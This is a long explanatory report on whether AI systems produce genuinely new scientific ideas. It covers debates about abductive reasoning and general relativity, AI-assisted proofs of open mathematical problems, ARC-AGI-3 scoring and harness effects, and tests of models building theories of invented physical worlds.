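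The invented cases fit this interpretation poorly. They have no history to recall, yet accuracy on them fell even further when the names were replaced, from 83% to 25%. Replacing the names may have made the cases harder to understand, because names carry meaning as well as clues to history. The new names may also have misled the model, since 25% is well below chance. The experiment is a good warning that a correct answer about a famous discovery can come from memory. But it had only five cases, so it cannot show how much of a model's scientific judgment comes from memory. The model also only had to choose between finished explanations, which is much easier than inventing one.

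### Zahavy's argument

Perhaps the history of science can settle the question if no experiment yet can. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity to argue that language models lack a kind of reasoning that scientific invention requires. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, takes three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when Newton's law and a planet's position give its future path. Induction infers the rule from many cases. Abduction starts with a surprising result and proposes something that would explain it. Astronomers used abduction when they proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions, but their explanation was wrong.

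The argument has four steps:

1. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted almost all the data. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce.
2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction starts from axioms and the theory needed new ones.
3. Einstein found the crucial axiom, the equivalence principle, by imagining what a person would feel while falling from a roof or standing in an accelerating lift.
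4. Language models process descriptions of the physical world and have no such experience to draw on. They are therefore "structurally incapable" of this step.

Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the theory from the assumptions Einstein had by 1915. It might even have caught the mistake that made Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann abandon nearly correct equations in 1913, delaying Einstein by two years. Zahavy proposes supplying the missing step with simulated worlds in which an AI can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable and observing what happens.

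### Does the history support "structurally incapable"?

The first step is largely right about how the theory began, but data mattered more later. By 1915 Einstein knew that the 1913 version failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and the revised version's success that November was strong evidence for it. Experiments had also shown that inertial mass, which resists acceleration, and gravitational mass, which gravity pulls on, were equal to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory gave no reason for this equality, though assuming it caused no prediction error. A system that looks for fewer assumptions, and not just better predictions, would have had this equality to explain.

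Zahavy replies that the theory looked simple only once it was finished, and that Einstein had to go through more complicated versions first. This is a good objection to a search like autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it immediately improves the score. A search that can temporarily keep a worse version would not have this problem.

Deduction also gets closer to the equivalence principle than the second step suggests. For a falling body, Newton's law gives

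*m* × *a* = *q* × *g*,

where *m* is the inertial mass, *q* the gravitational mass, *a* the acceleration and *g* the strength of gravity. Since *m* and *q* are equal, *a* = *g* for every body. An observer who is falling too also accelerates at *g*, so the body's acceleration relative to the observer is *g* − *g* = 0. It floats, as if there were no gravity. This takes only school algebra, and a simulator built on Newton's laws would show the same thing.

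Einstein treated a known fact about falling bodies as a principle for all of physics, including light and clocks. The algebra does not show that the principle extends that far. He assumed that it does, and concluded that gravity bends light and slows clocks. A language model could easily write down this principle, but the difficult part was seeing that it deserved years of work.

The third step describes how Einstein reached the theory, but other routes may exist. Balani and Panda (2026) discuss two replies to Zahavy in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. The first is that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. This route does not depend on imagining a fall, but it was not available in 1911, before quantum field theory existed. The second is that Einstein may have recognised two separately developed ideas as one,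 which might not require a body.

Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed units. They say that Planck acted because the classical theory predicted infinite energy. Historians usually give measurements a larger role. New data contradicted the formula that Planck had defended, so he fitted a better one and then looked for assumptions that would yield it. On either account, he did not need to imagine a bodily experience. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives a further example from particle physics, where physicists introduced the charm quark to make certain unwanted reactions cancel, and experiments confirmed it later.

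Balani and Panda still think that language models lack a physical penalty that grows with the size of their errors and forces them to give up a bad rule. They cite tests in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar tasks to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while its uncertainty about the next token hardly changed. This is a weakness, but it does not show that the penalty has to be physical. A research agent can compare its theory with data and reject it when the errors are large, even if a wrong prediction uses no more electricity than a right one.

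The history therefore gives the fourth step little support. That step also applies less clearly to current systems, which can process images and video and write and run simulations. Zahavy says that ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles unrelated to the school-science test, requires an abductive leap, and language models now solve many of those puzzles. The history supports the narrower claim that neither fitting the known anomalies nor deducing from accepted axioms was enough to produce general relativity, but it does not establish that a language model could never make the remaining step.

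In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) agree that current AI does not work the way Einstein did, but they see no fundamental limit on its creativity. Their evidence includes recent AI results in mathematics, which make it hard to argue that AI is generally unable to find unexpected ideas. As of July 2026, however, they knew of no AI discovery in physics that introduced a successful new principle or mathematical framework.

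They argue that the hard part is choosing between ideas. A large enough search will produce many new principles, but someone has to estimate which are worth the effort and lead to tests that could prove them wrong. Leading physicists seldom write down how they make such choices, so models have little to learn from. Training also pulls models towards familiar answers, while a new theory may look wrong to most experts for years. This explanation fits the equivalence principle better than Zahavy's does, because the principle was easy to state but its importance was hard to see.

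Shalyt and colleagues suggest letting AI systems propose temporary axioms, derive their consequences with algebra software and revise the axioms that lead to contradictions. They would test such systems on historical cutoffs and invented worlds with hidden laws. If a system could rediscover old theories but found no new ones, they argue, part of the reason might be that the remaining physical theories are too complex or too hard to test.

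## What do AI's solutions to open mathematical problems show about novelty?

During 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A correct solution to an open problem cannot be a copy of an answer in the training text, so these results are the strongest evidence against the view that a trained system can't go beyond what it was trained on. Where specialists have been able to follow the proofs, they mostly describe them as applying known ideas to problems where nobody had used them before.

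An AI's solution can count as evidence of novelty only if the problem was actually open. On Christmas Day 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that a language model had solved a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Specialists have examined later results much more closely.

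### How number theory refuted the unit distance conjecture

Place *n* points on a flat surface. How many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? With four points, the corners of a square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős asked in 1946 how the maximum grows with *n*, and conjectured that it is at most

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

for some constant *C*. The exponent is a little above 1, and the excess shrinks to zero as *n* grows, though very slowly. If *C* is 1, the excess is 0.38 for a million points and still 0.18 for 10¹⁰⁰ points. To refute the conjecture, someone had to find ever larger arrangements in which the excess stays above a fixed positive number.

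When OpenAI announced the result in May 2026, it explained that mathematicians had believed square grids were essentially the best arrangement. Two grid points are √65 apart if the squares of their horizontal and vertical steps add up to 65, as 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² do. Counting order and direction, each point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance, and shrinking the grid makes the distance 1. 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes split in two if we allow the imaginary unit *i*: 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at the right distance, so *k* such primes give 2ᵏ choices. But more choices require larger primes, which require a larger grid, which is why the excess shrinks.

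An internal OpenAI model replaced the grid with points from larger number systems. A number field is the system we get by adding a solution of a polynomial equation to the ordinary fractions. Adding *i* gives a field of degree 2, and other equations give higher degrees. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, nine mathematicians whom OpenAI asked to examine the proof, present a simplified version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). In outline, it works like this:

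1. Choose some small primes and a field of high degree *d* in which each of them splits into *d* factors. The factors form *d*/2 pairs, so a single prime now offers 2^(*d*/2) choices.
2. Use these choices to build a large set *U* of numbers that all have magnitude 1. Not every choice gives an actual number in the field, but enough of them do.
3. Plot all the field's numbers that have a certain denominator and stay below a certain size. Adding a member of *U* to one of them moves it by exactly one unit, often onto another point of the set.
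4. Repeat with fields of higher and higher degree, using the same primes.

The method works because the number of points and the size of *U* now both grow exponentially with the degree. If, to use invented figures, each extra degree multiplied the number of points by 1,000 and the size of *U* by 2, each point would have about *n*^0.1 neighbours at distance 1, however large *n* became. The excess would stay at about 0.1 instead of shrinking.

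The obstacle is that in most families of fields, the numbers become more thinly spread as the degree rises, so a region of a given size contains too few of them. The root discriminant measures this spread. In 1964, Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields in which the root discriminant stays bounded.

Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to Golod and Shafarevich and to two later groups of number theorists. Others had also counted numbers of magnitude 1 in a fixed field. The new steps seem to be letting the field's degree grow and applying the result to distances between points. In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, but the two ideas came from distant branches of mathematics, and specialists in the problem had not combined them.

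People chose the problem, checked the proof and simplified it, while the model found the argument. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the number theorist Arul Shankar credited AI models with "original ingenious ideas". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* was less enthusiastic, noting that the tools were not new. Several of the experts thought a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample.

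OpenAI had invited these mathematicians to comment, and one of them, Jacob Tsimerman, took a job there in July. The later work that used the idea is better evidence than their comments. Within weeks, mathematicians had substantially improved the bound. Four of them, including Thomas Bloom, also used related techniques to refute a version of another Erdős conjecture, which held that the sums or the products of a set of numbers must grow quickly. People carried out this follow-up work, but the AI's result gave them something they could use, which studies in the community of 936 agents rarely did.

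### A different first move

In April 2026, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro Erdős problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets. These are sets in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. One way to measure such a set is to add up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every number *a* in it, which gives 0.91 for this example. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether the total can exceed 1 by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as the set's smallest number grows. The model proved that it can't.

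Price gave the model only the problem statement. He said he could not verify the answer, so mathematicians had to check it, and several of them later wrote a paper on the result with him and Barreto. Physics World reports that people had worked on the problem for 60 years, always starting from Erdős's probabilistic framing. The model started from a different framing and reached a proof in less than a page. Jared Duker Lichtman, a specialist in primitive sets, called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026) includes a more reserved comment, that the jury is "still out on the long-term significance".

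The specialists stayed close to what they had seen. They had learned the problem together with a standard first step, and the model's prior evidently gave more weight to a different one. A model that favours familiar approaches can therefore still choose one that is unfamiliar in a particular field, especially if it was trained on text from many other fields.

### Joining three lines of work on the primes

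In August, a research version of Anthropic's Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function is an infinite sum, and the inputs at which it equals zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised the proven minimum to 67.2%.

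A staff member who is not a mathematician had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. In a second session, about 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half and found the new bound. The staff member mostly sent encouragement. Barreto and Price had similarly noticed that an earlier OpenAI model made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved. Models have probably learned from their training text that attempts on famous problems fail, and this can stop them before they reach an idea they could find.

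Claude combined methods by Aryan and by Baluyot and colleagues with work that Bombieri published in 2000. It built an algebraic object, a quadratic form, in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. It then bounded the number of positive directions using only two averages. In the simplest inequality of this type, if a list of numbers has a positive sum *S* and their squares add up to *Q*, then at least *S*²/*Q* of the numbers are positive. Anthropic regards treating both kinds of zero together as the bold step.

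In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". This is compatible with Anthropic's account, since the result joined known parts in a previously unknown way. Maynard did not see how these methods could lead to a solution of the Riemann hypothesis, which remained unsolved until November.

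### The proofs of October and November

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, the most important of which was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that these real parts are all exactly ½, while the quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that they stay some fixed distance from 0 and 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one relies on previously unnoticed connections between old ones. The proof draws partly on Alexander Dunn's techniques, and he called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". OpenAI named no individual authors, so outsiders cannot tell how much its staff contributed.

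Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself on 20 November. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would make certain sums over the primes fluctuate too much. The hard part of the proof is showing that a combination of these sums stays small over arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. This rules out zeros to the right, and a known symmetry then rules out zeros to the left. To bound the sums up to *x*, the proof uses chains of about √*x* theta lifts, or about a thousand in a row when *x* is a million. A theta lift is an existing operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another.

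People contributed more here than in the spring and summer cases. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the result seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, though Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The result is therefore good evidence of what a mathematician and a model can find together, but weaker evidence of what a model would find alone.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent checking programs have accepted all of it, but specialists do not yet understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Until specialists understand the proof, nobody can say with confidence how new its ideas are.

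### How well does the sceptical reading hold up?

In the spring and summer, sceptics said that AI was finding counterexamples and applying known tools in new areas, but not creating new theories or questions. Unlike a proof, which has to cover every case, a counterexample can be a single object found by luck. The sceptics' point about counterexamples looked strong in July, when models refuted the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture and two others within two weeks, as the blogger Alberto recounts. In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents found another counterexample, a case in which the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids break down.

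This objection no longer holds, because the later quasi-Riemann and Riemann proofs both establish general statements. Finding a counterexample can also take originality. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had found its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by brute force. In August, Alpöge and Claude found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, a consistent way to label its points with complex numbers. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that an influential 1996 paper had asserted that no such structure could exist, so a system that only repeated the consensus in its training text would not have looked for one.

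The objection that AI relies on known tools has held up better, and Dunn's description of the quasi-Riemann proof supports it directly. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with steps spread over the equivalent of 12 fields and 29% of the links between steps joining different fields. Zador, who is not a mathematician, assigned the steps automatically, partly from file names. The Riemann proof is also extremely long, so it has more opportunities to draw on many fields. Two AI proofs and three human ones are too few to establish a general difference, but the results fit what specialists have said about the others.

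A proof can be original even if it uses known tools. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expected a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas" (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). By that standard, the unit distance proof is novel because it makes such a connection. Such results are hard to reconcile with Liu's claim that AI can only interpolate, unless interpolation includes any new use of existing ideas, in which case most human mathematics is interpolation too.

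The point about new theories still holds, but the evidence is thin. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics, said in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". In August, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company's latest model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. None of the results since then is known to have founded a field. But mathematicians recognise a good theory by how often it proves useful elsewhere, which takes years, and these proofs are a few months old. The August result is a small exception on new questions, because Claude chose its own target after failing at the one it had been given. It chose a number that mathematicians had been improving for decades, which was much less original than posing a new question.

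The record also includes many failures. Brown said that OpenAI's model had failed on other major problems, and in May a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that people could reasonably suspect that the famous problems AI solved just happened to be easy for it, but not in this case, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the test. That is a good answer for this problem, but one success doesn't show how often AI succeeds.

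### Why mathematics suits this kind of search

Mathematical proofs can be checked exactly. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, so a false proof has almost no chance of passing, and a system can discard wrong arguments without human help. Checking along the way also makes long proofs far easier to find. People still need to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended and to judge whether the theorem matters.

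Attempts are also cheap. DeepMind put the cost of its agent at a few hundred dollars per problem. If every attempt cost $300, each of the nine solutions cost about $12,000, including the failed attempts. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find its ten August results would cost roughly $2,000 in total. The Navier-Stokes search used 10,000 agents and must have cost much more, but even that needed no laboratory. Claude could test its ideas about the zeta function thousands of times against zeros that mathematicians had already computed.

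Tsimerman thinks that AI's advantage goes beyond trying every known method, because models can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians" without becoming overwhelmed. A specialist who spends a year on an unlikely approach may have nothing to show for it, while a model loses only some computing time and so is freer to follow unlikely connections. But AI's strengths are uneven across mathematics. In May, Bloom knew of nothing interesting that AI had done in category theory, one of the most abstract branches.

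### What carries over to experimental research

An agent in an experimental field could make the same kind of connection between distant literatures, but testing its ideas would be slower and less reliable. Claude went through 650 failed ideas in part of a session, whereas 650 week-long experiments run one after another in a laboratory would take twelve and a half years. If experiments gave false positives for 5% of bad ideas, 650 bad ideas would produce about 32 false discoveries. Lean would reject practically all 650.

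Some research outside pure mathematics has similar advantages. A computer scientist can prove that a new algorithm is correct and fast without running an experiment. Where a simulator is accurate and needs little compute, an agent can also try many unlikely ideas, though it may mistake a simulator error for a discovery. Williams suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, while Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". Much of experimental science lies between these views, because its ideas are testable but the tests are slow and noisy. A battery research agent might connect a forgotten paper on polymers with a new electrolyte in an afternoon, but would still need weeks of laboratory tests to learn whether the battery lasts longer.

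## How do models compare with people on unfamiliar tasks?

By late 2026, the best models could work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most people who finished the games. In March, the leading models had scored below 1% on games from the same set. A model's performance depends heavily on what the software around it lets it remember. The games are also a narrow kind of task. Models did much worse when they had to build a theory of an invented physical world, though that test used older models.

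### What makes a comparison fair?

A fair comparison needs a task that is new to both the person and the model, because a model may remember the answer to a famous puzzle that a person has to reason through. Both also need the same information and tools, since a person with a pencil isn't solving the same problem as a model that can run programs. Researchers should report who the people were, because ten passers-by are a weaker baseline than ten physicists. They should measure effort as well as success, since a program can eventually solve any small puzzle by trying every possible move.

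No task is new in every respect. People have years of experience with objects and games, and models have their training data. A comparison on unfamiliar tasks can therefore only measure how each handles a new problem given what it has already learned. The next section discusses the imbalance in prior experience.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, meets most of these conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. In the two earlier versions, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In the new version, the player has to take actions in a game to learn how it works.

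At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, this means pressing one of up to five keys, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, which later levels combine with new ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games designed so that outside knowledge would not help players. The games rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private,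 and made these harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. It did not select them for skill at puzzles. About ten people tried each game, once each. Participants earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. According to the foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models received the same prompt and the same list of available actions, and neither was told that this was an ARC test. The people had no scratch pad or code interpreter, and the official test gives models no tools either.

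At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100%. This means that each game was solved by at least two people, not that a typical person would solve them all. In the published records for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one of these games solved it, but 12 of the 14 who tried another failed. The private games are harder, so a model that solves nearly all of them has done what few, if any, of the testers could have.

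The choice of games also favours people. The foundation revised or rejected any game that fewer than two testers could solve, but it had no such rule for models. A low score therefore shows that a model lacks an ability that some people have. The test cannot show that people lack an ability that a model has, because it contains no games that people find impossible.

### How the score counts effort

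The score for a completed level is

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the model earns 1%. With 20 actions it would earn 25%. Squaring separates a model that has understood the game from one that is still trying moves at random. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. Reasoning does not count as an action, however long it takes.

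A model on the official leaderboard would not get to take those 100 actions. To save money, the foundation stops a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, which here would be 50. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed in that many actions scores only 4%. But the levels come in order, so a model that is slow to grasp the first one can't attempt the rest, even if it could have solved them. This could have lowered the scores of early models, although most of them probably couldn't have solved much more.

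The human baseline has also changed. It was originally set by the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize then found a level where players could not tell at the start which route was shortest, so one person's lucky guess could set a standard that careful reasoning would not reach. The baseline is now the median among players who completed the level. ARC Prize also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that good play on other levels can make up for one slow level. Together these changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

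The choice of baseline could matter much more for a strong model. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player needed 30, a model that also needed 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule but would score 100% under the new one. The median is a sensible definition of ordinary human performance, but a model can beat it without beating the best players.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

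None of the four leading models that the foundation tested at release scored above 0.5%. Two newer models did no better that spring, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The first large gains came in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, a record at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that gave it a better memory, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Later results come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a page that lists one score per model, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, who gives scores by harness:

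| Model | Result from | Standard harness | Harness with better memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the better memory, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. The organisation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

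Part of this margin may come from different incentives. The testers were paid for solving games, regardless of how many moves they used. A person may press five keys just to see what happens, while a model can reason at length before each move. Nobody told the models to save moves either, but their developers knew how the test was scored. People asked to use as few moves as possible might have come closer to Astra's numbers.

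Astra's advantage also disappears if we compare costs. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A low action count matters most when each action takes a lot of time or money, as in a laboratory where one experiment takes a week. When actions are quick and cheap, a person who needs more of them may still be better value.

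### What can the model remember between moves?

The standard harness discards a model's hidden reasoning after each action, so the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible reply. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. It preserves the hidden reasoning between actions and summarises older parts of the conversation when they become too long.

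OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a public game. No leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, while eight of the eleven people who tried the game had solved it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used the same set-up for every developer, without special settings, to keep the comparison between models fair. It now publishes both kinds of score.

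The shared harness has an obvious advantage for comparing models with each other, but the provider adapter seems fairer for comparing them with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. A person who forgot every thought after each key press and had only a page of notes would probably do much worse too. The adapter also contains nothing specific to these games, so using it does not mean that engineers solved part of the puzzle in advance.

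With the standard harness, more reasoning usually helped Astra, and its score ranged from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. A model at that setting should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from keeping a fuller record of the game.

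A harness can also make a model write its ideas in a testable form. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program. The harness compares the program's predictions with what has already happened in the game, and the model corrects the program when they disagree. The model can then plan its moves inside the program without using up actions in the real game. With its weights unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with the harness and 13.33% without it, though the harness also gave it a second try at games where it had scored below 80%.

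Smaller systems can also benefit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) used an open model that ran on a single GPU without internet access. Each agent tested its guesses with short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. The best version scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. It did no training on the test games, so it learned about them only from its current input and its own files.

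In these tests, the models could learn a new game from limited experience as long as they had somewhere to record what they learned. A research agent with a poor log may, like a model in the standard harness, lose a correct explanation before it can use it.

### How unfamiliar were the games?

The private games were new, but models may have practised on similar ones. A developer can generate thousands of such games and train a model to solve them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of ARC, on purpose or by accident. Its evidence is a reply in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt contained neither the mapping nor the name of the test.

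The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern is consistent with the model having been trained on similar games, but the test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

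The foundation's early experiments show that a good strategy for one game may be useless in another. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, which shows that the model could read the grid. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

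GPT-6 Astra did well across the 55 private games on which ARC Prize tested it, so a trick that works in only a few games is unlikely to explain its results. Practice with the general format may still have helped. The games were probably outside the models' training distribution in their rules but not in their general form. People who play many video games have a similar advantage, but the human testers included people with and without that experience, whereas a developer can give a model as much practice as it likes.

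### Theories of invented worlds

Scientists have to state the rules they discover, which a player doesn't need to do to win a game. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) asked three models to build theories of worlds with different laws of physics from ours. The prompts described events in everyday language and avoided modern physics terms, to make it harder for the models to repeat textbook physics.

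Each test had four stages:

1. The model read 10 to 12 observations and proposed rules to explain them.
2. It rewrote the rules so that someone else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
3. It used these rules to make numerical predictions about new situations.
4. It reviewed its earlier work and looked for mistakes.

Each stage took place in a fresh session, so the model had only its own written answers to work from. Two language models judged the answers, and a person decided the cases where they disagreed substantially. A run passed only if it passed the first three stages. Two of the worlds also had a check on the structure of the theory.

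In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the hardest, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World, even though Decay World did not have the additional check.

Since a run needed several successes in a row, a model could pass each stage most of the time and still have a low overall pass rate. For example, a model that passed each of three independent stages 74% of the time would pass all three about 40% of the time, which matches the 6 out of 15. Fifteen runs are also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 18% would fail all fifteen about one time in twenty.

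In Decay World, the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the size of the change wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. The world where force depends on velocity shows how this can happen. A constant force there moves an object at a constant speed, so pushing for twice as long moves it twice as far. In our world, an object that starts from rest would accelerate and go four times as far. A model that used our world's law would correctly predict a longer distance but get the ratio wrong.

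This is the pull towards the training data described earlier in the report, and it would be easy to miss here because a research agent that predicted the direction of every effect correctly would look as if it had understood the new theory. The models were also poor at catching such errors. When an earlier stage contained a mistake, their reviews reported none at least two-thirds of the time.

Zhang scored the models against fixed criteria, so we can't tell from the pass rates whether people would do better. Physics students might also slip back to the familiar laws. People with no physics training might have an advantage in the first world for the wrong reason, because many already believe that an object needs a constant push to keep moving.

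The models were also from the same generation that scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, before the improvements of July and September, so their results are a poor guide to how GPT-6.2 or Fable 5.2 would do in Decay World. The four-stage design is still useful because it shows where a model goes wrong, not only whether it reached the right answer.

### Can a model pass with the wrong rule?

A correct answer to an unfamiliar question is good evidence that a model has learned something that carries over, but the model may still have learned the wrong rule. Suppose pressing a key in a game makes a block slide until it hits a wall. If every room so far has been four cells wide, the rule "the block moves up to four cells" fits just as well. A test with new colours, shapes and starting positions would be out-of-distribution, but a model using either rule would pass it. Only a test in a wider room could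 distinguish the two rules.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation Is Hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) designed two tasks on which common kinds of neural network failed with unfamiliar cases. They then built networks with assumptions suited to the tasks. These networks could score almost perfectly on the unfamiliar cases without learning the intended features. The researchers therefore argue that a high score is not enough to show that a network has learned parts it can recombine, and that one must also examine what it has learned.

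This is easier with a small network than with a commercial model whose weights are private. One alternative is to ask for the rule in writing, as Zhang did, and derive from it a prediction that a rival rule would not make. Another is to have the model write the rule as a program. In one set-up where it could run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote separate programs for a maze game's routes, combat and moving guards, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. A person can read such programs and try them on cases that the game never presents.

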